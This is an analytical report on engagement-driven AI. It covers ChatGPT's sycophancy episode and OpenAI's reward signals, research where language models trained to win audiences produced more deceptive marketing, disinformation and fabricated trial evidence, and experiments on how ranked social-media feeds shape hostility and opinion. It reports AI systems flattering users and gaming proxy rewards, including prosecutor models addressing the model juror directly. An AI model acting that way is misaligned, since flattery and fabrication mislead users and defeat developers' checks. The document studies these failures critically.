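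The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause a failure in combination, which is what OpenAI thinks may have happened. Suppose the primary signal has 6 parts of the weight and engineers test two new signals of 2 parts each, both of which score the replies as thumbs-up does. Either new signal alone has a quarter of the total weight, and the accurate reply still scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.675, so an engineer who tested each change separately would approve both. Together the new signals have 40% of the weight, and the flattering reply scores higher.

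Dropping user ratings would have its own drawback, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes another way OpenAI used user data, known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and training favoured the kind they picked. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose the better of two models' replies. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

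### GPT-5, "Code Orange" and the end of GPT-4o

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a training signal against flattery. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's safety tests, the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. In the invented example with a thumbs-up weight of 0.40, the accurate reply might have a sycophancy score of 0.1 and the flattering reply 0.7. Subtracting a tenth of each score brings their totals to 0.67 and 0.65, so the accurate reply again scores higher, even though the thumbs-up weight hasn't changed.

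On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, but OpenAI did not give the original rates. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that this is a large improvement but warns that training to reduce sycophancy may, in the long run, produce flattery that people don't notice. The risk is greatest if OpenAI used the same scoring method to train and test the model, because the test would then miss the same flattery that the training missed.

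Many users found GPT-5 cold, and within days Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying subscribers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Public complaints, which had led OpenAI to move away from flattery in April, led it to move part of the way back in August.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". OpenAI grades urgent problems yellow, orange or red, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the New York Times that Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Journal also reports a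 code orange about growth in October, and an earlier one about sycophancy in the spring.

OpenAI could also attract more daily users without flattery by making ChatGPT faster and more reliable, as Fidji Simo, who led its product efforts, wanted to do. But in December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms that he ordered a push to improve ChatGPT at the expense of other projects. The Journal quotes the memo as calling for "better use of user signals" to put OpenAI at the top of rankings like LM Arena. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said that such signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. The Journal also reports that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI replied that it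 balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had already adjusted its training to keep such feedback from having too much influence.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026), which Quiroz-Gutierrez converts to roughly 100,000 people. The figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves. The company also said that these users' feedback had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still build on the model after its removal, and some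 of its admirers used that access to make their own versions.

### Release tests since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over personality problems, even when A/B results look good. The GPT-5 figures appeared three months later. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

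OpenAI's 2026 system cards give mental health a prominent place. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has headings for disallowed content, images and simulated mental health conversations, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without publishing the result, but readers of that chapter can't look up the score as they could for GPT-5.

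OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes how the simulations work. An artificial user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its answers, and the test counts how many of the model's messages comply with safety policy. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Long simulated conversations can expose faults that a fixed list of single questions would miss. But a chatbot that told Dana, the user in the invented hospital dispute, that she was obviously right and her opponents heartless would probably comply with all of these policies. Political flattery needs its own test, such as asking the model the same question first as a supporter of the merger and then as an opponent, and comparing the answers.

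Anthropic has had a sycophancy test since 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that some experts were astounded that OpenAI did not. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 for sycophancy before its release. The company reported that Opus 4.5 and two smaller models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1, according to the fact-checking note *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model trained not to flatter can presumably become discouraging instead, so a low sycophancy score isn't enough to show that its advice is good.

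These percentages can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude flatters more, because each company reports its own tests and compares a new model with one of its older ones. To compare them, an outside evaluator would have to give both chatbots the same questions.

### Competition or a measurement error

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* takes roughly the view that the race caused the April failure, and states that management approved HH to prioritise engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more cautiously that performance metrics won out over the testers' impressions, which shows what managers relied on but not why. Their article describes heavy pressure on OpenAI from investors and from competitors such as Google, but does not report that a competitor's launch hurried the April decision. The update was the fifth of its kind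 in less than a year, so its timing needs no special explanation.

The history of the return rate is another problem for this explanation. OpenAI began tracking usage in early 2023, when it was well ahead and Google was rushing to catch up. A company in the lead can still want growth because its investors expect it.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have measured the wrong thing and corrected the mistake after people complained. In its first statement, the company said it had paid too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison, a software blogger, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames lapses in quality control. The rollback is the best evidence for this view. If the four employees are right, HH brought users back more often, and a company interested only in engagement would have kept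 it.

However, only HH was corrected "within days". GG had the same fault and stayed in use. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the A/B test may have better reflected what the quieter majority liked. If so, the mistake was to assume that a reply people like is a good reply, and a larger A/B test with the same measures would not have revealed it. Complaints are a poor safeguard against this mistake because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain.

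For April, the evidence supports the measurement error better than it supports competition as the explanation. The evidence for competition is much stronger from October onwards, when Turley cited competitive pressure in setting a target for daily users and Altman tied the use of user signals to a public ranking of rival models. Those documents show that rivalry made the proxy that had misled OpenAI in the spring more valuable to the company. They do not show that later models became as sycophantic as HH, and OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5 suggest that they did not.

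Anthropic faced the same competition, so its earlier test is also evidence against the simple explanation that competition leaves no time for such precautions. Its customers may have made a difference, though. By late 2025 it was slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, while ChatGPT depended on more than 800 million weekly users, many of whom wanted a companion as well as a tool. A company that sells mainly to businesses has less to gain from a chatbot that people enjoy talking to every day.

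## Language models trained to win over an audience

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked the question. An advert, a campaign speech or a social media post has to please many people, and it competes with other texts for the same customers, votes or likes. El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on the results of such contests and measured how often the models misbehaved before and after. They published the paper in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their headline results come in pairs:

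- 6.3% more sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9% gain in vote share, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
- 7.5% more engagement on social media, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour

The Hebrew Bible describes Moloch as a god to whom people sacrificed children. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name for traps in which competition drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants.

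### How the contests worked

El and Zou trained two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model worked from a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article. Its instructions were to write a sales pitch true to the description, a compelling speech faithful to the biography, or a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Training then went as follows:

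1. The model writes competing texts from the same material.
2. Twenty simulated people compare the texts, comment on them and choose the one they would buy from, vote for or like. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all twenty.
3. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discard the losing text and train the model to make texts like the winner more likely.
4. In text feedback, they also train the model to predict the audience's comments, which gives it some information about why a text won.

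The simulated people have short biographies, some borrowed from fiction, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country.

After training, the new model competed against the original. The "gain" is the number of percentage points by which the new model's share of the choices exceeded 50%, so a 6.3% increase in sales means that simulated shoppers chose its pitch 56.3% of the time.

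### What the percentages mean in posts and speeches

The figures for misbehaviour are on a different scale because they show the rise relative to the original rate. A rise of 188.6% could mean an increase from 1 post in 100 to about 2.9, or from 20 posts in 100 to about 58. The original rates, which are in the paper's detailed results, are mostly low.

| Headline rise | Model and training method | Share of choices won | Rate before | Rate after | Extra cases per 100 texts |
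|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing, 14.0% | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.3 |
| Election disinformation, 22.3% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 1.3 |
| Populist rhetoric, 12.5% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 3.3 |
| Social media disinformation, 188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 3.1 |

The untrained Llama model promoted harmful behaviour in about 1.3% of posts written for the second audience. A 16.3% rise from that rate would add about two posts in a thousand.

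Low rates of disinformation can still matter on a large site. If users of Plaza, the invented social media company, published a million AI-written posts a day, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% would mean about 31,000 more posts with disinformation each day.

One reader of Language Log complained about the "spurious precision" of the headline figures, and the complaint is fair for deceptive marketing. El and Zou ran each test three times. The untrained Llama model misrepresented products in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of its pitches, and the model trained with text feedback did so in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%. A single run accounts for the whole 14.0% rise. The social media result is much steadier. Qwen's rate was between 1.5% and 1.8% in every run before text feedback and between 4.6% and 4.9% in every run after it.

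Two of the three headline pairs also combine results from different versions of the models, so they don't show how one model changed. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, and deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in that version. The 4.9% gain in votes also came from Llama, but the rises of 22.3% and 12.5% paired with it came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4% in votes. Combining results doesn't always exaggerate the problem, since disinformation rose by 26.2% in the version of Llama that gained 4.9% in votes.

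Disinformation can explain only a small part of Qwen's gain on social media, although the word "bargain" suggests that the success came from dishonesty. If the 3.1 extra posts per hundred that contained disinformation won every contest, where honest posts would have won half, Qwen's share of likes would have risen by about 1.6 points. It rose by 7.5, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Populist rhetoric could explain more of Qwen's 2.4-point gain in votes. The same calculation attributes at most 1.7 points to it, assuming that populist speeches never lose.

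### What the detector counted

GPT-4o judged every text by answering a yes-or-no question about it. For disinformation, the question was whether the text introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source material. This differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, because it excludes lies that contain no quantitative claims and includes correct statistics that came from elsewhere.

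In one of the paper's examples, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model (Qwen or Llama) wrote a post with no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning the post correctly said at least 78, and after text feedback it said 80. The error matters in a report of a massacre, but few people would call it disinformation. The example also suggests an innocent cause, which is that if audiences like specific details, the trained models will write more numbers, and some will be wrong.

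The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which candidates also use themselves. The biography of David Kustoff, which El and Zou give as an example of the material, says that he is ready to challenge how things are done in Washington, so a faithful speech for him might well count as populist. In other speeches, the model went beyond the candidate's material. In one, an untrained model called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", and the trained versions added an accusation against the other side by having him oppose "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Of everything the paper measures, this kind of change is most clearly connected with affective polarisation.

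The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand, ten positive and ten negative for each of the five questions. GPT-4o caught 8 of 10 misrepresentations in sales pitches but only 6 of 10 cases of harmful encouragement. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 10 non-populist speeches as populist.

Ten clean texts per question are too few to test a detector when the fault is rare. A detector that wrongly flags 1 clean post in 100 has a 90% chance of making no mistakes on ten of them, yet its false alarms would account for more than half of the 1.7% rate measured for untrained Qwen. False alarms would not create a rise if they were equally common before and after training. They could create one if the trained models wrote in a style that set off the detector more often, and only a much larger check by hand could rule this out.

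### Where the effect was missing

With the first audience, misbehaviour rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of fault. The two exceptions were both in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by 14.7% after rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9% after text feedback, although the posts won more likes than before. Deception in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57.1% and 39.6% under the two methods, but the pitches won hardly any extra sales.

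The second audience produced a weaker effect. Misbehaviour rose in 13 of the 20 combinations and fell in the other 7, although the models' gains in popularity were about as large as before or larger. Averaged over both models and both methods, election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. Populist rhetoric rose in all eight combinations across the two audiences, by between 6.2% and 24.5%, which makes it the most dependable result in the study. El and Zou call populism and misrepresentation the robust findings and say the other faults are sensitive to how they describe the audience.

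A chart in the paper makes the link between gains in popularity and rises in misbehaviour look more consistent than it was, because it includes only cases in which both increased under both training methods. It therefore omits Llama's more popular and more accurate posts.

The instruction to stick to the facts did not prevent the rise, and El and Zou conclude that current safeguards are fragile. But the instruction didn't fail altogether, since more than 95% of Qwen's posts still contained no unsupported number after training. The untrained models had the same instruction and sometimes broke it too, so training made an existing fault more common.

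### Real people as the audience

El and Zou tested one version of Llama on people. They recruited two groups of 20 online, excluded one person from each for failing attention checks, and showed the remaining participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained model and one from the original. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Simulated shoppers had preferred the same model's descriptions 55.9% of the time.

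The agreement is impressive, though less certain than the paper's significance test implies. The test treats all 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of descriptions, and a few unusually good descriptions could have influenced many of the choices. A second experiment with new products would be more informative than further answers about the same 49 pairs.

The result also shows only that people liked the trained model's descriptions, not how they respond to misrepresentation. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation, so the participants were mostly choosing between honest ones. They had no product to inspect or return. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things about the world and may punish a seller or a candidate for inventing facts. Nobody has run the human test on the speeches or posts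 from their experiments.

Political posts may be harder to simulate than product descriptions, because the reaction to a post depends partly on who shared it. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara compared simulated survey respondents with participants in three real surveys about believing and sharing misinformation. They found that the simulations gave too much weight to attitudes and ignored social networks. An audience of isolated characters reading two posts side by side also has no social network.

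Some evidence from a commercial product suggests that success with an artificial judge can fail to carry over to real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model that its developers tuned for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over nine months of live use, engagement grew and the model broke instructions 78% less often. But engagement among real users fell with version 12, even though a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people will prefer, favoured that version in 70.7% of comparisons. The developers now advise keeping that figure below 65%. El and Zou's models won by smaller margins than this, which is reassuring, but a company that kept training for a higher score could run into the same problem.

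### Whether rivalry is needed

The competing texts in training came from the same model, although the paper's subtitle refers to language models that "compete for audiences". No second company adjusted its own model in response. The experiment therefore tests whether a system learns whatever scores well on a proxy measure, but provides little evidence about whether rivalry makes firms choose that proxy.

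The closest follow-up so far also had no competitor. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the probability of guilt stated by the juror, a larger language model. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify than in an ordinary argument.

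Fabrication rose far more than in El and Zou's contests. Before training, the prosecutors invented about one claim per trial when facing a juror who was initially 10% sure of guilt. After 100 rounds of training, they invented more than six. They had also learned phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which sound like attempts to persuade a language model and would probably not sway a human juror. This is a reason not to apply the numbers to people, but rewarding the prosecutors for changing minds, and not for honesty, still increased fabrication.

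The experiment also suggests that instructions are a weak defence. When the researchers gave the models definitions of forbidden tactics, the models' reasoning reflected the rules, but their speeches still broke them. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting the number per trial by more than half while the prosecutors still became about 26% more persuasive than before training. Adding good examples written by a stronger model improved the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor's persuasiveness by 48.5% and reduced its forbidden tactics by 60.5%. False and misleading claims were harder to remove than bullying. As in GPT-5's training against flattery, a model improves on the faults that its developers account for in the reward, provided that they can detect them.

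Fine-tuning may also reduce accuracy regardless of what the audience wants. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less truthful after fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that fine-tuning on Reddit posts reduced truthfulness about as much. No audience had rewarded these models. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so part of the rise they found could have a similar cause, and Qwen's deceptive but unsuccessful sales pitches fit this explanation. The comparison is loose, however, because their models learned from their own writing instead of posts by others. A third model trained on randomly chosen texts from each contest could test the explanation. If it misbehaved as much as the model trained on the winning texts, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

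*KARMA* (2026) offers evidence that the preferences do matter. It trained language models on a reward built from karma, the score that Reddit users give one another by voting. Factual accuracy fell on both tests, even in a version where the models never saw any Reddit posts and learned only from the reward. The votes came from real people, which answers one objection to El and Zou's simulated audience. But the reward-only version also reduced toxic language and most of the biases measured, which challenges the view that all harms increase together.

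### When platforms pay creators for engagement

Some platforms pay creators based on how much engagement their posts attract. The payment affects a creator much as a reward signal affects a model. A creator might ask a chatbot for two versions of a post, publish both and copy the style of the more popular one, which amounts to rejection fine-tuning by hand.

Payments could also create the competition that El and Zou's training lacked. Suppose that Plaza pays a dollar per hundred likes, and that two creators who cover the same news share 10,000 likes between them. If both use the untrained Qwen model, each earns $50. If one switches to the version trained with text feedback, and real users react as the simulated ones did, she earns $57.50 and her rival earns $42.50. The rival then switches too. Both earn $50 again, but the share of their posts with unsupported numbers has risen from 1.7% to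 4.8%. Either would earn less by switching back alone. Plaza could change this by withholding payment for posts found to be false, much like the penalty in the Old Bailey experiment, but it would have to pay someone to check the posts.

Technical barriers would not stop a creator or a campaign from trying this. Each of El and Zou's training runs took an hour or two on a single processor. OpenAI's systems blocked fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini on the election material but allowed it for the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could avoid that safeguard by downloading Qwen or Llama and training it without anyone's permission.

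Field evidence for these effects is thin, and there appears to be no direct replication of El and Zou's experiment. A platform could test whether paying for engagement makes posts less accurate or more hostile by randomly assigning creators to engagement-based pay or a flat fee and comparing their posts. Comparing paid creators with unpaid ones would not show this, because people who already write inflammatory posts have the most to gain from joining a payment scheme.

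Researchers studying AI-made political posts would also need to know which posts a model wrote, who saw them, and whether those readers later felt colder towards the other party. Counting the posts circulating before an election would not show any of this, since a thousand posts might reach only people who were already convinced. El and Zou had simulated voters choose between two speeches but did not ask them how they felt about the losing candidate's supporters.

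## Ranked feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram

El and Zou's simulated voters read both speeches before choosing one, but people on X, Facebook or Instagram see only a small part of what they could read, selected by a ranking algorithm. Researchers have tested these algorithms on thousands of real users, and the results look contradictory. One experiment on X changed how people felt about the other party, another changed their opinions but not those feelings, and a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed neither.

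### From many predictions to one score

Like X, Facebook combines its predictions about each post into one number, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls a "relevance score". On Instagram, the predictions include how likely the user is to enjoy a post, skip it or swipe through all its pictures, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. Signals of enjoyment include the time the user spends on a post and whether they take a "positive action", such as commenting. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, watching a video in it and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

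Viewing time is as ambiguous as replies are. Suppose Plaza, the invented company, weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and each second of viewing at 0.01. Dana's feed has room for one more post about the hospital merger. In one candidate, a nurse explains which wards will move. Plaza's model estimates a probability of 0.12 that Dana will like it, a probability of 0.01 that she will reply, and a viewing time of 8 seconds. The other candidate mocks the merger's supporters as too stupid to read a map, and its estimates are 0.04, 0.03 and 14 seconds.

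- Nurse's post: 0.12 + (10 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 8) = 0.30
- Mocking post: 0.04 + (10 × 0.03) + (0.01 × 14) = 0.48

The mocking post ranks higher despite having only a third as many predicted likes. Dana looks at it for longer because it annoys her, and 14 seconds of viewing add the same amount to the score whether she is annoyed or pleased.

Facebook also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to make predictions about other posts. If Plaza did the same, it might estimate a 50% chance that Dana would call the nurse's post worth her time and a 20% chance for the mocking post. With a weight of 1 on this prediction, the nurse's post would total 0.80 and the mocking post 0.68, so the nurse's post would come first. Any weight above 0.6 would produce the same order. But Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so feeds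 are still built mainly to predict engagement.

There is some evidence that replies have this effect on the real X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions in the research it covers. The posts users replied to often clashed with their values, unlike most of the posts they liked or reposted. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* adds that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with users' stated values. Epstein, one of the researchers, was more cautious than the headlines about how the two findings are connected, saying there is "some evidence" that the algorithm learns more from replies than from more common actions.

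### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

A user's feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking promotes them, because the user follows angry people, or because the user enjoys such posts. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate these explanations, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

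The results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| What users rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
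| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 would mean that a random political tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. A difference of 0.17 would give only 55%, where 50% means no difference. The ranking therefore had a large effect on the tone of political tweets and a small one on how readers felt about the other side after each tweet.

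The last row of the table is the best evidence that engagement is a faulty proxy for what users want. Users wanted the political tweets picked by the algorithm less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them, so their own tastes cannot fully explain the selection. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, and a company that looked only at those tests would have concluded that its users were satisfied. Readers also reported more of every emotion measured with the ranked feed, including both happiness and anger. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger, because platforms want people to come back.

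Ranking feeds by what users say they want would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the tweets that its user had rated as most wanted, the feeds became less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The method worked better when the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by putting those without hostility first. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without filling the feed with tweets from the user's own side.

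The audit recorded how people felt seconds after each tweet, which gives little evidence of how they feel a month later. Its participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed is an imperfect record of what people would choose for themselves, because they first saw some of the accounts they follow in the ranked feed. This last problem matters a great deal for experiments that switch ranking off.

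### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers have to control who sees hostile posts to find out whether those posts change people's feelings for longer than a few seconds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X, without the company's help, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their browser extension intercepted each batch of posts, and a language model scored the political ones before the feed appeared. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

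The model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, approval of political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of politically charged facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

The team ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024. In one, the extension moved hostile posts down for half of the participants. Each post dropped by its position multiplied by its score and by ten, so a post in third place with five of the eight features dropped 150 places. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, so most of these posts effectively disappeared, though anyone who scrolled far enough would still find them. Chenyan Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University's news site that, because of concerns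 about censorship, the team removed no posts. In the other experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics. Both experiments had control groups with unaltered feeds and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline.

Participants rated the other party's supporters on the feeling thermometer before and after. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

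- With hostile posts moved down, ratings were 2.11 degrees warmer than in the control group (0.15 to 4.06).
- With hostile posts added, ratings were 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17).

Each interval comes close to zero, so neither result would be convincing alone. Together they are much stronger evidence, because the two experiments used different people and produced opposite effects, as predicted. If hostile posts made no difference, the chance of two results at least this large in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 3,000.

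Short surveys inside the feed showed similar shifts. Participants' feelings were 3.24 degrees warmer and their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were moved down. When hostile posts were added, feelings were 2.56 degrees colder and anger about 5 points higher. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted, since the team measured it only once after the experiment, on the following day. Piccardi and colleagues compare its size to about three years of rising affective polarisation in the United States, but unlike that national trend, the effect may fade once participants uninstall the browser extension.

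Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 completed the study. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups. Participants are unlikely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X and the rest guessed wrong. They were not typical users, because the team excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened, and asked the others to use X every day on a computer.

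The experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings, but not that X's algorithm favours them. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, though both attracted more than non-political posts. About a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile, so an algorithm could increase hostility simply by promoting politics. The invented weights that put the mocking post above the nurse's illustrate a more direct way for an algorithm to increase hostility, but the experiment found no support for it.

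### Switching the whole ranking on or off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test X's ranking algorithm. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed both of the study's surveys. Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching ranking on and switching it off.

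| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Effect of switching on, in percentage points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
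| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues combined party loyalty and affective polarisation into one measure, and neither switch changed it. The estimated effect of switching on was −0.004 SD.

The intervals in the table are wide because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. When a survey asks several questions about the same subject, one could also show a significant result by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved to the right by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21), which is better evidence than any single row of the table.

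A small shift in the feed's political balance seems to have been enough to have an effect. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The types of account shown differed more. In the ranked feed, news organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

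The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn, however, that their sample is too small to compare such groups reliably. If the pattern is real, Republicans moved further to the right of Democrats, which increases issue polarisation even if neither party's supporters like the other side any less.

The result also comes from one platform at one time, after Elon Musk had bought it and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Musk's ownership may not explain the result, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that such effects depend partly on what a platform's owner wants. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not change average opinion.

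Participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% compared with 20.9%). The researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the results and concluded that it does not explain them. Of those who finished, 85% said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned feed.

### Why switching off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on the accounts people follow. Users who switch to the ranked feed see posts from accounts they don't follow, including those of conservative activists, and some start following these activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these users keep seeing the activists' posts after they leave the ranked feed.

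To check part of this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study, including the feeds of people who no longer used them. Posts by conservative accounts made up 9.0 percentage points more of the chronological feed (2.6 to 15.5) among people who had switched to the ranked feed than among those who had stayed on the chronological feed. By contrast, people who switched ranking off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

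A lack of data alone does not explain why switching off the ranked feed showed no effect, because three times as many people took part in that half of the study as in the other half. The published P value for policy priorities implies an interval from about −1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, which excludes a full reversal of the 4.7-point shift. For views on the Trump investigations, the implied interval is about −3.6 to 1.6 points, so opinion may have moved back a little.

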